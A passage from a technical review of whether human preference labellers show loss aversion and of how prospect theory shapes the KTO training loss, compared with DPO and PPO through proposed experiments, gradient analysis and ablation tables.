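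Other studies show that the format of the task changes what labellers respond to. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group checked answers for specific errors before giving an overall score, while another gave only the overall score. Errors were more closely related to the overall scores in the group that had checked for them. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how much weight labellers put on flaws, and it shows that the weight depends on what they are asked to do. It can't show loss aversion, because no matching group looked for merits.

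Ratings and comparisons can also disagree. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found cases in which people rated one answer higher but preferred the other in a direct comparison. When explaining their comparisons, people focused on differences between the answers, such as one sounding slightly unnatural. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers use both methods to judge answers to 30 legal tasks, which a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' comparisons closely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, while their scores on a detailed checklist barely matched it, at 0.150.

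If labelers use each answer as a reference point for the other, we would expect them to show a preference when they compare answers but not when they rate them separately. Simpler explanations also fit this pattern. Small differences are easier to see side by side, and a checklist can leave out the qualities that distinguish a good answer.

The items a labeller has just seen may also affect their scores. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one person, after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, felt inclined to score the next ones as less subjective. This resembles a reference point that shifts during a session. But it is one person's impression, and a shifting reference point doesn't imply that losses count for more than gains.

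### The order of the answers

Order effects are the most relevant to loss aversion, because the first answer read is a natural reference point. A labeller who judged the second answer against the first, with a λ above 1, would tend to favour the first. For the two medical replies in the earlier example, such a labeller would pick the one they read first 58% of the time if λ were 1.31, and 77% of the time if it were 2.25.

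Some human data show no preference for the first answer. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared people's preferences with those of three language models on pairs of answers in random order. People chose the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time, while all three models favoured it. This is evidence against strong loss aversion around the first answer in that dataset, although the comparison was not designed to test for it.

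Two explanations could reconcile an even split with loss aversion. The labellers may have used a different reference point, such as what they expected from a chatbot. Or labellers with a λ above 1 may have cancelled out those with a λ below 1, as in the earlier example of a mixed workforce.

A preference for the first answer would not be enough to prove loss aversion. In August 2009, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange began listing equally scored answers in random order instead of by age. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used the change to measure the effect of position. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was listed first than when the order was random. This advantage grew with the number of answers on the page, as it would if some readers stopped reading before the end.

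### The labeller's state

Working conditions may also affect labels. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that labellers under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose 20% of labels come from stressed labellers, and stress raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The share of all labels favouring that answer then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the fitted reward difference. With β at 0.1, this would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift, because it is always toward the comforting answer.

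The framework consists of a hypothesis, five predictions, a method for auditing models and a plan for a pilot study. It contains no label data, and the figures of 20% and 15 points are illustrations. The evidence that labelling can be distressing comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material. The most direct prediction is that the more of this material labellers see, the more they prefer validating answers. Testing it requires companies' private records. Even a positive result would not be evidence of loss aversion, since stress could make people value comfort more regardless of their reference point.

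### The missing estimate

A search of arXiv, which hosts much of the research on machine learning, found no study that estimates λ, a reference point or a gain-loss asymmetry from people's labels on text. The search could have missed work in psychology or marketing journals, and it did not specifically target comparisons of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The closest results concern language models, so they cannot establish how people label. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated λ from models' choices between gambles and found values from 0.88 to 1.585. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) studied seven models that score answers. Adding unfavourable cues lowered their scores, while favourable cues made little difference on average. That looks like loss aversion, but it could also arise if the scores started near the top of the scale, with more room to fall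 than to rise.

Without an estimate of loss aversion among labelers, papers on training methods often borrow the general theory. *SeaPO* (2025) justifies the value function in KTO, the training method based on prospect theory, on the grounds that people are more sensitive to losses than to equivalent gains. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) likewise takes loss aversion from prospect theory's account of uncertain events. Both papers apply a finding that comes mostly from gambles to people who judge finished text. The finding may hold for them too, but even the estimates of loss aversion for money disagree.

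Existing datasets are unlikely to show whether labellers are loss-averse, mainly because they can't separate loss aversion from a belief that some qualities matter more than others. Suppose a factual error lowers an answer's chance of being preferred by more than a useful extra detail raises it. The labeller may be loss-averse, or may simply think that accuracy matters more than detail. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs the same difference between two answers to count as a gain in one condition and as a loss in another. Ordinary preference data don't record which answer, if any, the labeller treated as the starting point.

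JudgmentBench uses checklists that add points for merits and subtract points for flaws such as invented facts. A group of lawyers scored answers with these checklists and also compared answers directly, so a researcher could test whether a one-point flaw affects the comparisons more than a one-point merit. But legal experts chose the points when they wrote the checklists, so a larger effect for flaws might only mean that the experts subtracted too few points for them.

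Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are similarly ambiguous. Many thumbs-down ratings could mean that users feel losses strongly, have high expectations, or rate answers only when they are annoyed.

Preference datasets also lack much of the information needed to test for loss aversion. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used datasets rarely include repeat judgements of the same output by the same person, which makes it hard to separate any bias from noise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that labeller identities are not reliably available and that records of what a labeller saw earlier are usually missing. Without identities, a researcher can't check whether labellers' different values of λ cancel out. Lambert observes that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them, and that the effects of small changes in the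 labelling interface are not well studied.

### A test for loss aversion in labels

An experiment could give labellers the reference point that these datasets lack. Labellers would see one answer marked as the assistant's current version and another marked as a proposed replacement, and choose which the assistant should give. Each answer would be the current version half the time. The current version would appear equally often on the left and right, so that the effect of its position could not be mistaken for the effect of being the reference point.

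The researchers would write the answers so that detail and accuracy vary separately. They could start from one text and add or remove correct details and factual errors, then have experts check the result. Let A be ahead of B by g points on detail and behind by l points on accuracy, measured by how much each difference matters to a neutral labeller. Three models of the labeller give different log-odds of choosing A, with choice sharpness set to 1:

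| Model | A is the current version | B is the current version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | g − l | g − l |
| Position bias | g − l + c | g − l − c |
| Loss aversion | λ × g − l | g − λ × l |

Here c is a bonus for the current version that does not depend on what the answers contain. Swapping the roles of the two answers does not change the log-odds under plain noise. It changes them by 2c under position bias and by (λ − 1) × (g + l) under loss aversion. Only loss aversion makes the effect of swapping grow with the size of the differences between the answers.

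The next table shows how often labellers would choose A in four kinds of pair. It uses a λ of 1.69, the median estimate from gambling experiments, and a position bias that has the same effect as loss aversion on the third pair. The first percentage in each cell applies when A is the current version and the second when B is.

| A compared with B | Plain noise | Position bias | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
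| Same content in different words | 50%, 50% | 74%, 26% | 50%, 50% |
| 1 point more detail, equal accuracy | 73%, 73% | 88%, 49% | 84%, 73% |
| 2 points more detail, 1 point less accuracy | 73%, 73% | 88%, 49% | 92%, 58% |
| 3 points more detail, 2 points less accuracy | 73%, 73% | 88%, 49% | 96%, 41% |

The third pair alone could not distinguish position bias from loss aversion, because position bias with the same bonus would give the same two percentages if A led by about 1.3 points overall instead of 1. The first pair distinguishes them best because its answers differ only in phrasing. Switching from one to the other loses nothing, so a loss-averse labeller has no reason to keep the current version.

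The researchers can estimate λ from the second pair, where A and B are equally accurate. The log-odds of choosing A are λ × g when A is current and g when B is current, so dividing the first by the second gives λ. If the difference were two points of detail instead of one, both log-odds should double and the ratio should stay the same. Pairs that differ only in accuracy would give a separate λ for accuracy, which could be different. The researchers do not need to know whether detail or accuracy matters more, because they compare the effect of each difference as a loss with its effect as a gain.

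People might also keep the current version because a comparison is hard. Answers that trade one quality for another are harder to compare, so this habit could widen the gap between the third and fourth pairs, just as loss aversion would. The two explanations make different predictions when the answers differ in only one respect. As the better answer becomes more obviously better, the habit should fade, whereas loss aversion predicts that swapping the roles will change the log-odds more.

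The experiment would need exact repeats, several days apart, to show how often labellers change their minds when nothing else has changed. If agreement is about 68% on exact repeats and no lower when the roles are swapped, the swap has had no detectable effect. Wu's findings suggest that many labellers would not notice if a pair they had already seen returned with its roles swapped. But about a third of the explanations in the swapped trials still matched the original choice, so the interval should be long enough for labellers to forget.

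The number of judgements required is manageable. If λ is 1.31, labellers would choose A in the third pair 83% of the time when it is current and 67% when it is not. About 115 independent judgements in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Showing that the effect grows from pair to pair would take more judgements, and testing whether λ differs between people would require each labeller to judge many pairs.

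A second experiment could test whether labellers' expectations act as their reference point. It would adapt a design from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), in which people watched a virtual dog behave badly, fairly well or well in two early sessions and then gave feedback on a final one. Feedback on the dog's first step in the final session tended to be positive if it had behaved badly before and negative otherwise. In a version for text, labellers would read answers from a weak, a middling or a strong model before accepting or rejecting the same target answer. A difference in acceptance rates between these groups would show that their standard had shifted. If the three models are evenly spaced in quality, loss aversion also predicts that, compared with the middling model, the log-odds of acceptance fall more after the strong model than they rise after the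 weak one.

If swapping the current version had no effect beyond ordinary noise, the Bradley-Terry model would be adequate for that kind of comparison, and the λ estimated from gambles would not apply to it. Labellers could still be loss-averse around a fixed standard of their own, which comparisons alone can't reveal.

A constant effect would mean position bias. Developers could correct most of it by randomising the order of the answers, because the pooled labels would still depend only on the difference in quality between them. Randomising would not be enough if the effect grew with the size of the trade-off, because the pooled labels would then undervalue answers that trade one quality for another, as in the earlier example with answers X, Y and Z.

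Labellers could instead favour the replacement more strongly as the differences grow. That would indicate a λ below 1, which Chapman and colleagues found in about half of the American public.

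## How prospect theory becomes a training loss

Nobody has yet estimated λ from labels on text, but developers can borrow from prospect theory without that estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the theory's formula for how a person values an outcome to a number computed from the language models. The resulting method, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), trains a model on single answers marked desirable or undesirable. They also defined a wider family of losses with the same structure and showed that DPO belongs to it.

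### From dollars to nats

In a gambling experiment the outcome is a sum of money. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the implied reward instead:

r(x, y) = log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Implied reward is measured in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. It is 2.3 nats if the trained model gives an answer ten times the probability that the reference model gives it, and −2.3 nats if the trained model gives it a tenth of that probability. The numbers can become large because the logarithms add up over an answer's tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. In a 200-token answer, an implied reward of −50 nats means that the average token has become only about 22% less likely.

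The reference point is an expected implied reward, averaged over some distribution Q of answers to the same prompt. The value function v can be any curve that never falls as its input rises. If an answer's implied reward is 2.3 nats and the expected one is 1 nat, the answer counts as a gain of 1.3 and has the value v(1.3). A human-aware loss (HALO) is any loss that fits the form

loss = average over the data of a × v( r(x, y) − expected r under Q ) + constant

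The coefficient a can be any number except zero and can differ between examples. If v is increasing, a is negative for answers that training should make more likely and positive for those it should make less likely. The definition also allows a scaling factor on r. Only Q may depend on the two language models, so the developer must choose everything else in advance.

This definition places few constraints on the value function. A straight line qualifies, although it describes a person with no bias in how they value outcomes. A curve that is steeper for gains than for losses also qualifies. Ethayarajh and colleagues deliberately left out any requirement about curvature. They point out that a minority of people avoid risk over losses as well as gains, and that the implied reward is already a logarithm, so further curvature may not be needed. Under this definition, a training loss can therefore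 be "human-aware" without containing loss aversion or any other human bias.

The definition excludes some losses. If the trained model and the reference model are identical, every implied reward is zero, so a human-aware loss must equal the same constant whatever the model is. Conditional supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on good and bad answers with a marker to tell them apart, fails this test because its loss still depends on the probability the model assigns to the text. Sequence Likelihood Calibration also fails, because it adds an ordinary language-modelling term to a comparison of two answers. Both methods lack a comparison with a reference model. If human-aware losses perform better, that comparison could be the reason, even if it has nothing to do with how people judge gains and losses.

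### How DPO and PPO fit the definition

DPO learns from pairs, whereas the definition scores one answer at a time. The proof gets round this by treating the rejected answer as part of the prompt. The distribution Q then puts all its weight on the rejected answer, which makes that answer's implied reward the reference point. With β as the scaling factor, a = −1 and v(z) = log σ(z), the general form becomes the DPO loss. (The proof gives its constant for identical models as zero. The correct figure is 0.69, the loss for a tie, but any constant satisfies the definition.)

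The curve log σ(z) is steeper for losses than for gains. Its slope is 0.73 one unit below the reference point and 0.27 one unit above it, a ratio of 2.7. Ethayarajh and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO implicitly models loss aversion. However, the curve comes from taking the logarithm of the logistic probability in the Bradley-Terry model, which is the standard way to fit such a model, and Bradley-Terry assumes a labeller with no loss aversion. A spam filter fitted by logistic regression has the same curve, so the curve alone is not evidence that DPO models loss aversion.

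The asymmetry also differs from the one in the gambling experiments, where λ is a fixed ratio. In DPO, the slope at −z is e^z times the slope at +z, so the ratio is close to 1 when z is very small and reaches 7.4 when z is 2.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers often use to train a model against a reward model, is harder to express in this form. PPO scores each token by its advantage, which measures how much better or worse the token was than the model's usual choice at that point. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely, but removes the incentive for further change once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, say 20%, since the last version of the model, which serves as the reference model. If z is the token's implied reward, the value function is e^z, with a ceiling of 1.2 when the advantage is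 positive and a floor of 0.8 when it is negative. The coefficient a is minus the advantage.

The proof also requires the reference point to be zero. The average implied reward is never negative over tokens the trained model writes and never positive over tokens the reference model writes, so some mixture of the two sets of tokens has an average of exactly zero. For example, if the averages were 0.03 and −0.02 nats, the mixture would take 40% of its tokens from the trained model. This mixture satisfies the definition, but it is chosen to make the algebra work, and the proof gives no evidence that anyone judges text against it.

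PPO also does not consistently give losses more weight than gains. For a token with a positive advantage, a loss of one nat lowers the value by 0.63, while a gain of one nat raises it by only 0.20 because clipping caps the increase. For a token with a negative advantage, a loss of one nat lowers the value by 0.20, and a gain of one nat raises it by 1.72.

### The KTO loss

KTO starts from the value function that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced its power curve with the logistic function because the exponent made training numerically unstable. An exponent below 1 makes the slope infinite at the reference point, and at the start of training, when the two models are identical, every answer sits exactly there. The KTO loss for one answer is

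λ_D × [ 1 − σ( β × (r − z₀) ) ] if the answer is desirable
λ_U × [ 1 − σ( β × (z₀ − r) ) ] if the answer is undesirable

and training minimises its average over the data. Here z₀ is the reference point, while λ_D and λ_U are weights for the two labels. With β at 0.1, both weights at 1 and z₀ at 5 nats, an answer with an implied reward of 15 nats adds 0.27 to the loss if it is desirable and 0.73 if it is undesirable.

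KTO applies the first formula to every desirable answer, even if the answer's implied reward is below the reference point, z₀. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead describes KTO as choosing the formula by whether the implied reward is above or below z₀. Taken literally, that version would reward a model for moving any answer's implied reward away from z₀ in either direction, whatever the answer's label.

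In DPO the reference point is one rejected answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead assume that people judge an answer relative to everything the model might have written. They set the reference point, z₀, to the average implied reward over the trained model's answers, which equals the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. Calculating this properly would mean generating new answers throughout training, which is slow, so they use a faster approximation.

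The shortcut pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt, so a question about tax might get a recipe. The training program averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs and sets z₀ to that average, or to zero if the average is negative. If four mismatched pairs have implied rewards of 6, −2, 3 and 1 nats, z₀ is 2 for all four examples in the batch. If the first reward were −6, the average would be −1 and z₀ would be 0. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matching answers because people often picked those for being especially good or bad, which gives them unusually large implied rewards.

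*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* acknowledges that its estimate of the reference point, z₀, is biased. Replacing negative averages with zero pushes the estimate up, while a model that learns to avoid undesirable answers after any prompt pushes it down. The paper suggests that developers can set z₀ to zero if the model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable answers. The documentation for *KTO Trainer*, part of a widely used Hugging Face training library, advises processing at least four examples at a time, because the estimate is poor with fewer. This calculation has no obvious counterpart in a labeller's mind. Someone who reads an answer about tax may compare it with what they expect from the chatbot, but probably not with how much training has raised the probability of an unrelated answer, such as a recipe.

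The coefficient β sets how quickly the value levels off. With β at 0.1, a desirable answer 10 nats above the reference point has a value of 0.73, and one 50 nats above it has a value of 0.99. With β at 0.5, the first answer also has a value of 0.99. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe a higher β as more risk aversion over gains and more risk-seeking over losses. Yet they recommend 0.01 to 0.10 for larger models that have had supervised fine-tuning and 0.10 to 1.00 for smaller ones that have not. A labeller's attitude to risk cannot depend on the size of the model being trained, so in practice β is an optimiser setting, much like the β in DPO.

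The weights λ_D and λ_U stand in for the loss-aversion coefficient λ, but both are 1 by default, which means no loss aversion. Their main use is to correct for unequal numbers of the two labels. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

(λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) between 1 and 1.5

With ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. Once the weights correct for this imbalance, desirable examples count as much as undesirable ones overall, or up to 50% more, whereas loss aversion would make undesirable examples count more. The researchers chose this range by experiment and suggest that good answers raise scores on most benchmarks more than bad answers lower them. They add that a higher weight on undesirable examples may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

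Descriptions of KTO often miss this. Raheja and Pochhi write that its losses are asymmetric to reflect loss aversion. Hugging Face also says that the weights reflect human loss aversion, but on the same page it gives both defaults as 1 and explains that the weights counter an imbalance in the data.

### Which examples move the model

Training changes the model in proportion to the gradient of the loss. For one example in KTO, the gradient is the gradient of the answer's log-probability multiplied by

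λ × β × σ( β × (r − z₀) ) × [ 1 − σ( β × (r − z₀) ) ]

with a sign that pushes desirable answers up and undesirable ones down. For a DPO pair, the corresponding factor is β × [1 − σ(β × m)], where m is the preferred answer's implied reward minus the rejected one's. This factor multiplies the gradient of the difference between the two log-probabilities. The table gives both factors with β at 0.1 and λ at 1. The distance is r − z₀ for a desirable answer in KTO and m for a pair in DPO.

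| Distance in nats | KTO factor | DPO factor |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.0007 | 0.099 |
| −25 | 0.007 | 0.092 |
| −10 | 0.020 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| +10 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| +50 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

Both methods give little weight to examples the model already gets right by a wide margin, but they differ on examples it gets badly wrong. At −50 nats, DPO's gradient is about 150 times as large as KTO's.

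Suppose a user accidentally marks a false answer as desirable. If correct labels on similar answers have already made it 50 nats less likely relative to the reference point, the mistaken label has almost no effect on KTO training. In DPO, a pair with its labels reversed would still have nearly its maximum effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this as one reason why KTO tolerates noisy feedback. KTO lacks this protection at the start of training, when every implied reward is zero, so a mislabelled example has the same influence as a correct one until the rest of the data has moved the model away from it.

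The loss cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that is hard to learn. In a medical dataset, for example, most desirable answers might give advice directly, while a few rightly decline to because the question describes an emergency. If training on the common examples makes declining much less likely everywhere, the rare examples will have little effect under KTO just when they are most needed. Ethayarajh and colleagues recognise this risk of underfitting and recommend a lower β and more passes through the data. With β at 0.01, an answer at −50 nats still gets 94% of the maximum factor, compared with 3% when β is 0.1, but the same is true of a mislabelled answer. They conclude that DPO is likely to do better on consistent preference data, and KTO on data with enough noise and contradiction.

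The gradient also complicates Ethayarajh and colleagues' account of the reference point, z₀. They argue that if the model crudely raises the implied reward of a desirable answer, the KL divergence rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what specifically makes the answer good. But the program treats z₀ as a constant when computing each update, and they say its only purpose is to control how the loss levels off. If z₀ rises from 0 to 20, the gradient factor for a desirable answer at 20 nats goes up from 0.010 to 0.025, so training pushes the answer up harder. For an undesirable answer at −20 nats, the same change lowers the factor from 0.010 to 0.002. A rising reference point therefore strengthens the push towards good answers and weakens the push against bad ones, and does not directly hold back drift from the reference model.

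KTO's tolerance of wrong labels also has an explanation that requires no psychology. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses for which the loss on a correct label and the loss on the reversed label always add up to the same constant. The curve 1 − σ(z) is one of them, since its two losses add up to 1. If someone reverses 20% of the labels at random, the average loss on an example becomes

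0.8 × loss + 0.2 × (1 − loss) = 0.6 × loss + 0.2

This has its minimum in the same place as the original loss, so the errors weaken the signal without changing its direction. The DPO curve lacks this property because its two losses sum to 1.39 at a tie and to more as the margin grows.

Nishimori and colleagues prove their result for pairs, but the same algebra works for KTO's single labels if the reference point stays fixed, the two weights are equal, and good and bad answers are equally likely to be mislabelled. If labellers instead wrongly reject 10% of good answers and wrongly approve 30% of bad ones, the signal shrinks to 80% for good answers and 40% for bad ones. This has the same effect as making λ_D twice λ_U on clean data.

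### When labellers contradict each other

Theorem 4.3 of Ethayarajh and colleagues compares KTO and DPO on a prompt with two possible answers, A and B. A share p of the labellers, more than half, prefers A, and the rest prefer B. DPO reaches its optimum when

π(A) / π(B) = [ p / (1 − p) ]^(1/β) × π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)

With 60% of labellers preferring A and β at 0.1, the first term is 1.5^10, or about 58. If the reference model makes B more than 58 times as likely as A, the fully trained DPO model still writes B more often. For example, if B starts out 100 times as likely, DPO raises A's share from 1% to 37%, but B remains more common even though most labellers reject it. With 80% preferring A, B would have to start out about a million times as likely to remain more common.

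DPO is working as designed here. Its implied reward ranks A above B, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model limits how much that ranking can change what the model writes. Odds of 58 to 1 also correspond to a difference of only about 4 nats in log-probability between whole answers, which a few extra sentences in one answer could easily produce.

By the theorem, a KTO update makes A more likely relative to B if λ_D equals λ_U. This describes only the direction of a training step, whereas the result for DPO describes the end of training. The first steps of DPO also favour A, but DPO stops once A leads B by 4 nats of implied reward, the lead that a 60% majority justifies. KTO has no such stopping point and keeps pushing in A's favour, with diminishing force, as long as A has the majority.

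This is an advantage if the other 40% misread the question, because the model should then ignore them. But if they have good reasons for wanting something different, a model trained with KTO could eventually ignore their preference, while one trained with DPO would still reflect how divided the labellers were. Ethayarajh and colleagues note in their impact statement that favouring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

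KTO's guarantee can fail when λ_D and λ_U are not equal. Suppose a developer followed prospect theory and set λ_D to 1 and λ_U to 2.25. Answer A gets a desirable label 60% of the time and an undesirable one 40% of the time, so KTO pushes A down with a net force of 0.4 × 2.25 − 0.6 = 0.3. It pushes B down with a net force of 0.6 × 2.25 − 0.4 = 0.95. Since A and B are the only possible answers, their probabilities cannot both fall. If B starts out more than about three times as likely as A, the first update makes A even less likely, even though most of A's labels are desirable. The guarantee fails in this example once loss aversion is strong enough. KTO pushes A down for any λ_U above 1.5, including the median of 1.69 from the gambling experiments.

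### What remains of the original theory

| Part of prospect theory | What KTO does with it |
|---|---|
| Outcomes are amounts of money | Replaces them with implied rewards in nats |
| People measure outcomes from a reference point | Keeps this, but estimates the point from mismatched prompts and answers |
| Further gains and losses matter less and less | Keeps this, but makes it much stronger |
| Losses count for more than equal gains | Drops this at the default weights |
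| People distort probabilities | Leaves this out |

Replacing the power curve changes the shape of the value function as well as its numerical stability. The next table compares the 1992 value function with the curves in DPO and default KTO. The first two columns show the change in value from the reference point. For the two training losses, one unit is 1/β nats, or 10 nats when β is 0.1. The KTO figures are for a desirable answer.

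| Curve | Gain of 1 | Loss of 1 | Slope at a loss of 1, relative to a gain of 1 | Change in slope between a loss of 1 and a loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | +1.00 | −2.25 | 2.25 times | Falls by 12% |
| DPO | +0.38 | −0.62 | 2.7 times | Rises by 30% |
| KTO | +0.23 | −0.23 | Equal | Falls by 77% |

DPO and KTO each reproduce a different part of Kahneman and Tversky's original curve. DPO assumes unbiased labellers, but its curve is steeper for losses than for gains, which resembles loss aversion. It has no diminishing sensitivity to losses, because its slope keeps rising as they grow. KTO, which is named after Kahneman and Tversky, has diminishing sensitivity to both gains and losses but no loss aversion, their best-known effect.

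Sensitivity also diminishes far more sharply in KTO than in the original theory. Under the 1992 curve, a person at a loss of 50 is still about 63% as sensitive to a further loss as they were at a loss of 1. KTO with β at 0.1 is less than 3% as sensitive at −50 nats as at −1. KTO ignores badly wrong examples because of this levelling-off, and that is its main theoretical advantage. But the levelling-off comes from the logistic curve that replaced the one fitted to human choices. The original curve's unstable gradient near zero was a good reason to replace it, but the logistic curve's advantage cannot count as evidence for prospect theory.

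Changing the weights would not restore ordinary loss aversion either. Prospect theory applies λ to any outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO applies λ_D to every desirable answer, even one at −50 nats, and λ_U to every undesirable answer, even one at +50. Setting λ_U to 2.25 has the same effect on the average loss as including each undesirable example 2.25 times. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify this on the grounds that, by the end of training, all desirable answers should be above the reference point and all undesirable ones below it, so the label and the sign of the outcome would agree. They note that the two can disagree during training, and suggest that a future version could use a higher λ_D for desirable answers that are still below the reference point.

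### Gains and losses that nobody perceives

Unlike a participant in a gambling experiment, who knows how many dollars are at stake, a labeller sees only an answer's text, not the probability that either model gave it. Suppose a labeller approves an answer, and training on that label later raises the answer's implied reward from 0 to 20 nats. KTO now treats the answer as a large gain instead of a neutral outcome, even though nobody experienced a gain and the text and the labeller's opinion of it have not changed. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), a later paper that adds probability weighting, describes the outcome as the goodness of an output measured in units of information. But an answer's log-ratio measures how training has changed its probability, which would correspond to goodness only if the model had already learned what people want.

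There is a reasonable argument that they should correspond. In the derivation of DPO, β times the optimal model's implied reward equals the labeller's true reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting an expected implied reward removes that term. The result measures how much better the answer is to the labeller than an average answer from the distribution Q, and it makes sense to apply a human value function to that. However, the argument assumes the model is already optimal. At the start of training, every answer has an implied reward of zero, however good or bad it is. KTO also has a different objective from the one in that derivation, so a model trained with KTO need not satisfy the equation even at the end of training.

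KTO takes the labels as given and uses the value function to decide how much each one should influence training. It could apply the same curve to labels from a program that checks arithmetic answers. So even if the implied reward did measure quality, KTO would not model how labellers make choices. Such a model would predict the label a biased person gives to an answer of a given quality, which would let the developer infer the quality from the label.

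Jung and colleagues explain learning from approval and disapproval without prospect theory. They train a classifier to distinguish desirable answers from undesirable ones, using β times the implied reward as its score. They prove that the classifier's loss on a pair of preferred and rejected answers is always greater than the DPO loss on that pair, so minimizing the classifier's loss minimizes an upper bound on the DPO loss. For example, if the preferred answer scores 1 and the rejected answer scores −1, the classifier's loss is 0.63 and the DPO loss is 0.13. Subtracting a constant from every score can bring the two losses closer, and the best constant for a pair is the midpoint between its scores. In practice, they use the midpoint between the average scores of desirable and undesirable answers.

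That constant serves as a reference point, but it comes from algebra rather than from an assumption about people. The proof doesn't extend to KTO, whose loss on an answer can't exceed that answer's weight, while the DPO loss has no upper limit. Jung and colleagues' classifier also responds to badly wrong examples much as DPO does. With β at 0.1, a desirable answer 50 nats below the constant gets a gradient factor of about 0.1, compared with 0.0007 under KTO. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes this as an advantage, because the classifier keeps learning from such examples. The same behaviour would make it more vulnerable to wrong labels.

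Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the term "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware" programs, which engineers design around the limits of a machine. They explain that the term does not mean a simple loss function can fully capture human behaviour, and they say that no human-aware loss is best in every setting. In their conclusion, they suggest more boldly that these losses work partly because they reflect human biases in decision-making. The derivation gives little support for that, since the definition of a human-aware loss allows curves with no bias and default KTO has no loss aversion.

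## What training experiments show

Experiments could still support the suggestion by Ethayarajh and colleagues that these losses work partly because they reflect human biases. In 2024 the group trained seven language models from the Pythia and Llama families, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. These models are small by today's standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the paper contains the most direct tests of which features of KTO matter.

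The training data combined three public preference datasets: Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers, OpenAssistant's conversations, and one built from Reddit votes. For KTO, the researchers marked every preferred answer as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those that supervised fine-tuning would have taught the model to imitate.

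### KTO against DPO

Before testing KTO, the researchers compared two human-aware losses, DPO and a simplified PPO, with two methods that don't meet the definition, conditional fine-tuning and Sequence Likelihood Calibration. The simplified PPO had no reward model and gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. The human-aware losses did at least as well as the other two methods at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more. The simplified PPO matched DPO on every model except the largest, which is good evidence that the shape of a loss can matter as much as a carefully learned reward. The comparison is weaker evidence that human-aware losses work better because they are human-aware, since the four methods also differ in many other ways.

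When training began with supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that stage, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Much of the Llama result may be because DPO without supervised fine-tuning produced models that rambled and invented further turns of the conversation, whereas KTO left the length of answers roughly unchanged.

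To test whether KTO's success depended on data that began as matched pairs, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples for Llama-7B while keeping all the undesirable ones. KTO still outperformed DPO. With only a tenth of the desirable examples left, they gave each one 13.33 times the weight of an undesirable example. They also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant with only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. This model beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are nearly four points either way, so the experiment shows that KTO can work without pairs, but not that it is better than DPO without them.

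Workers at an annotation company also judged the Mistral models, choosing between a model's answer and the reference answer. They skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, which left 214 comparisons for each method. KTO won 72.9% of its comparisons and DPO 62.1%, a significant difference. In GPT-4's judgments, the gap was only 5 points. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that people's prospect-theoretic values, which pairwise preferences don't determine, may help to explain why the human gap was larger. Chance could equally explain it, because with samples of this size the 95% interval for the human gap runs from about 2 to 20 points, which includes GPT-4's figure.

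### Which parts of prospect theory help

The researchers then changed one part of KTO at a time while training a 7-billion-parameter model on the UltraFeedback dataset. The scores are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned starting model) | 39.0 | 46.3 |
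| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO with default settings | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point (z₀ set to 0) | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with DPO's curve, concave everywhere | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with undesirable examples weighted 2 to 1 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
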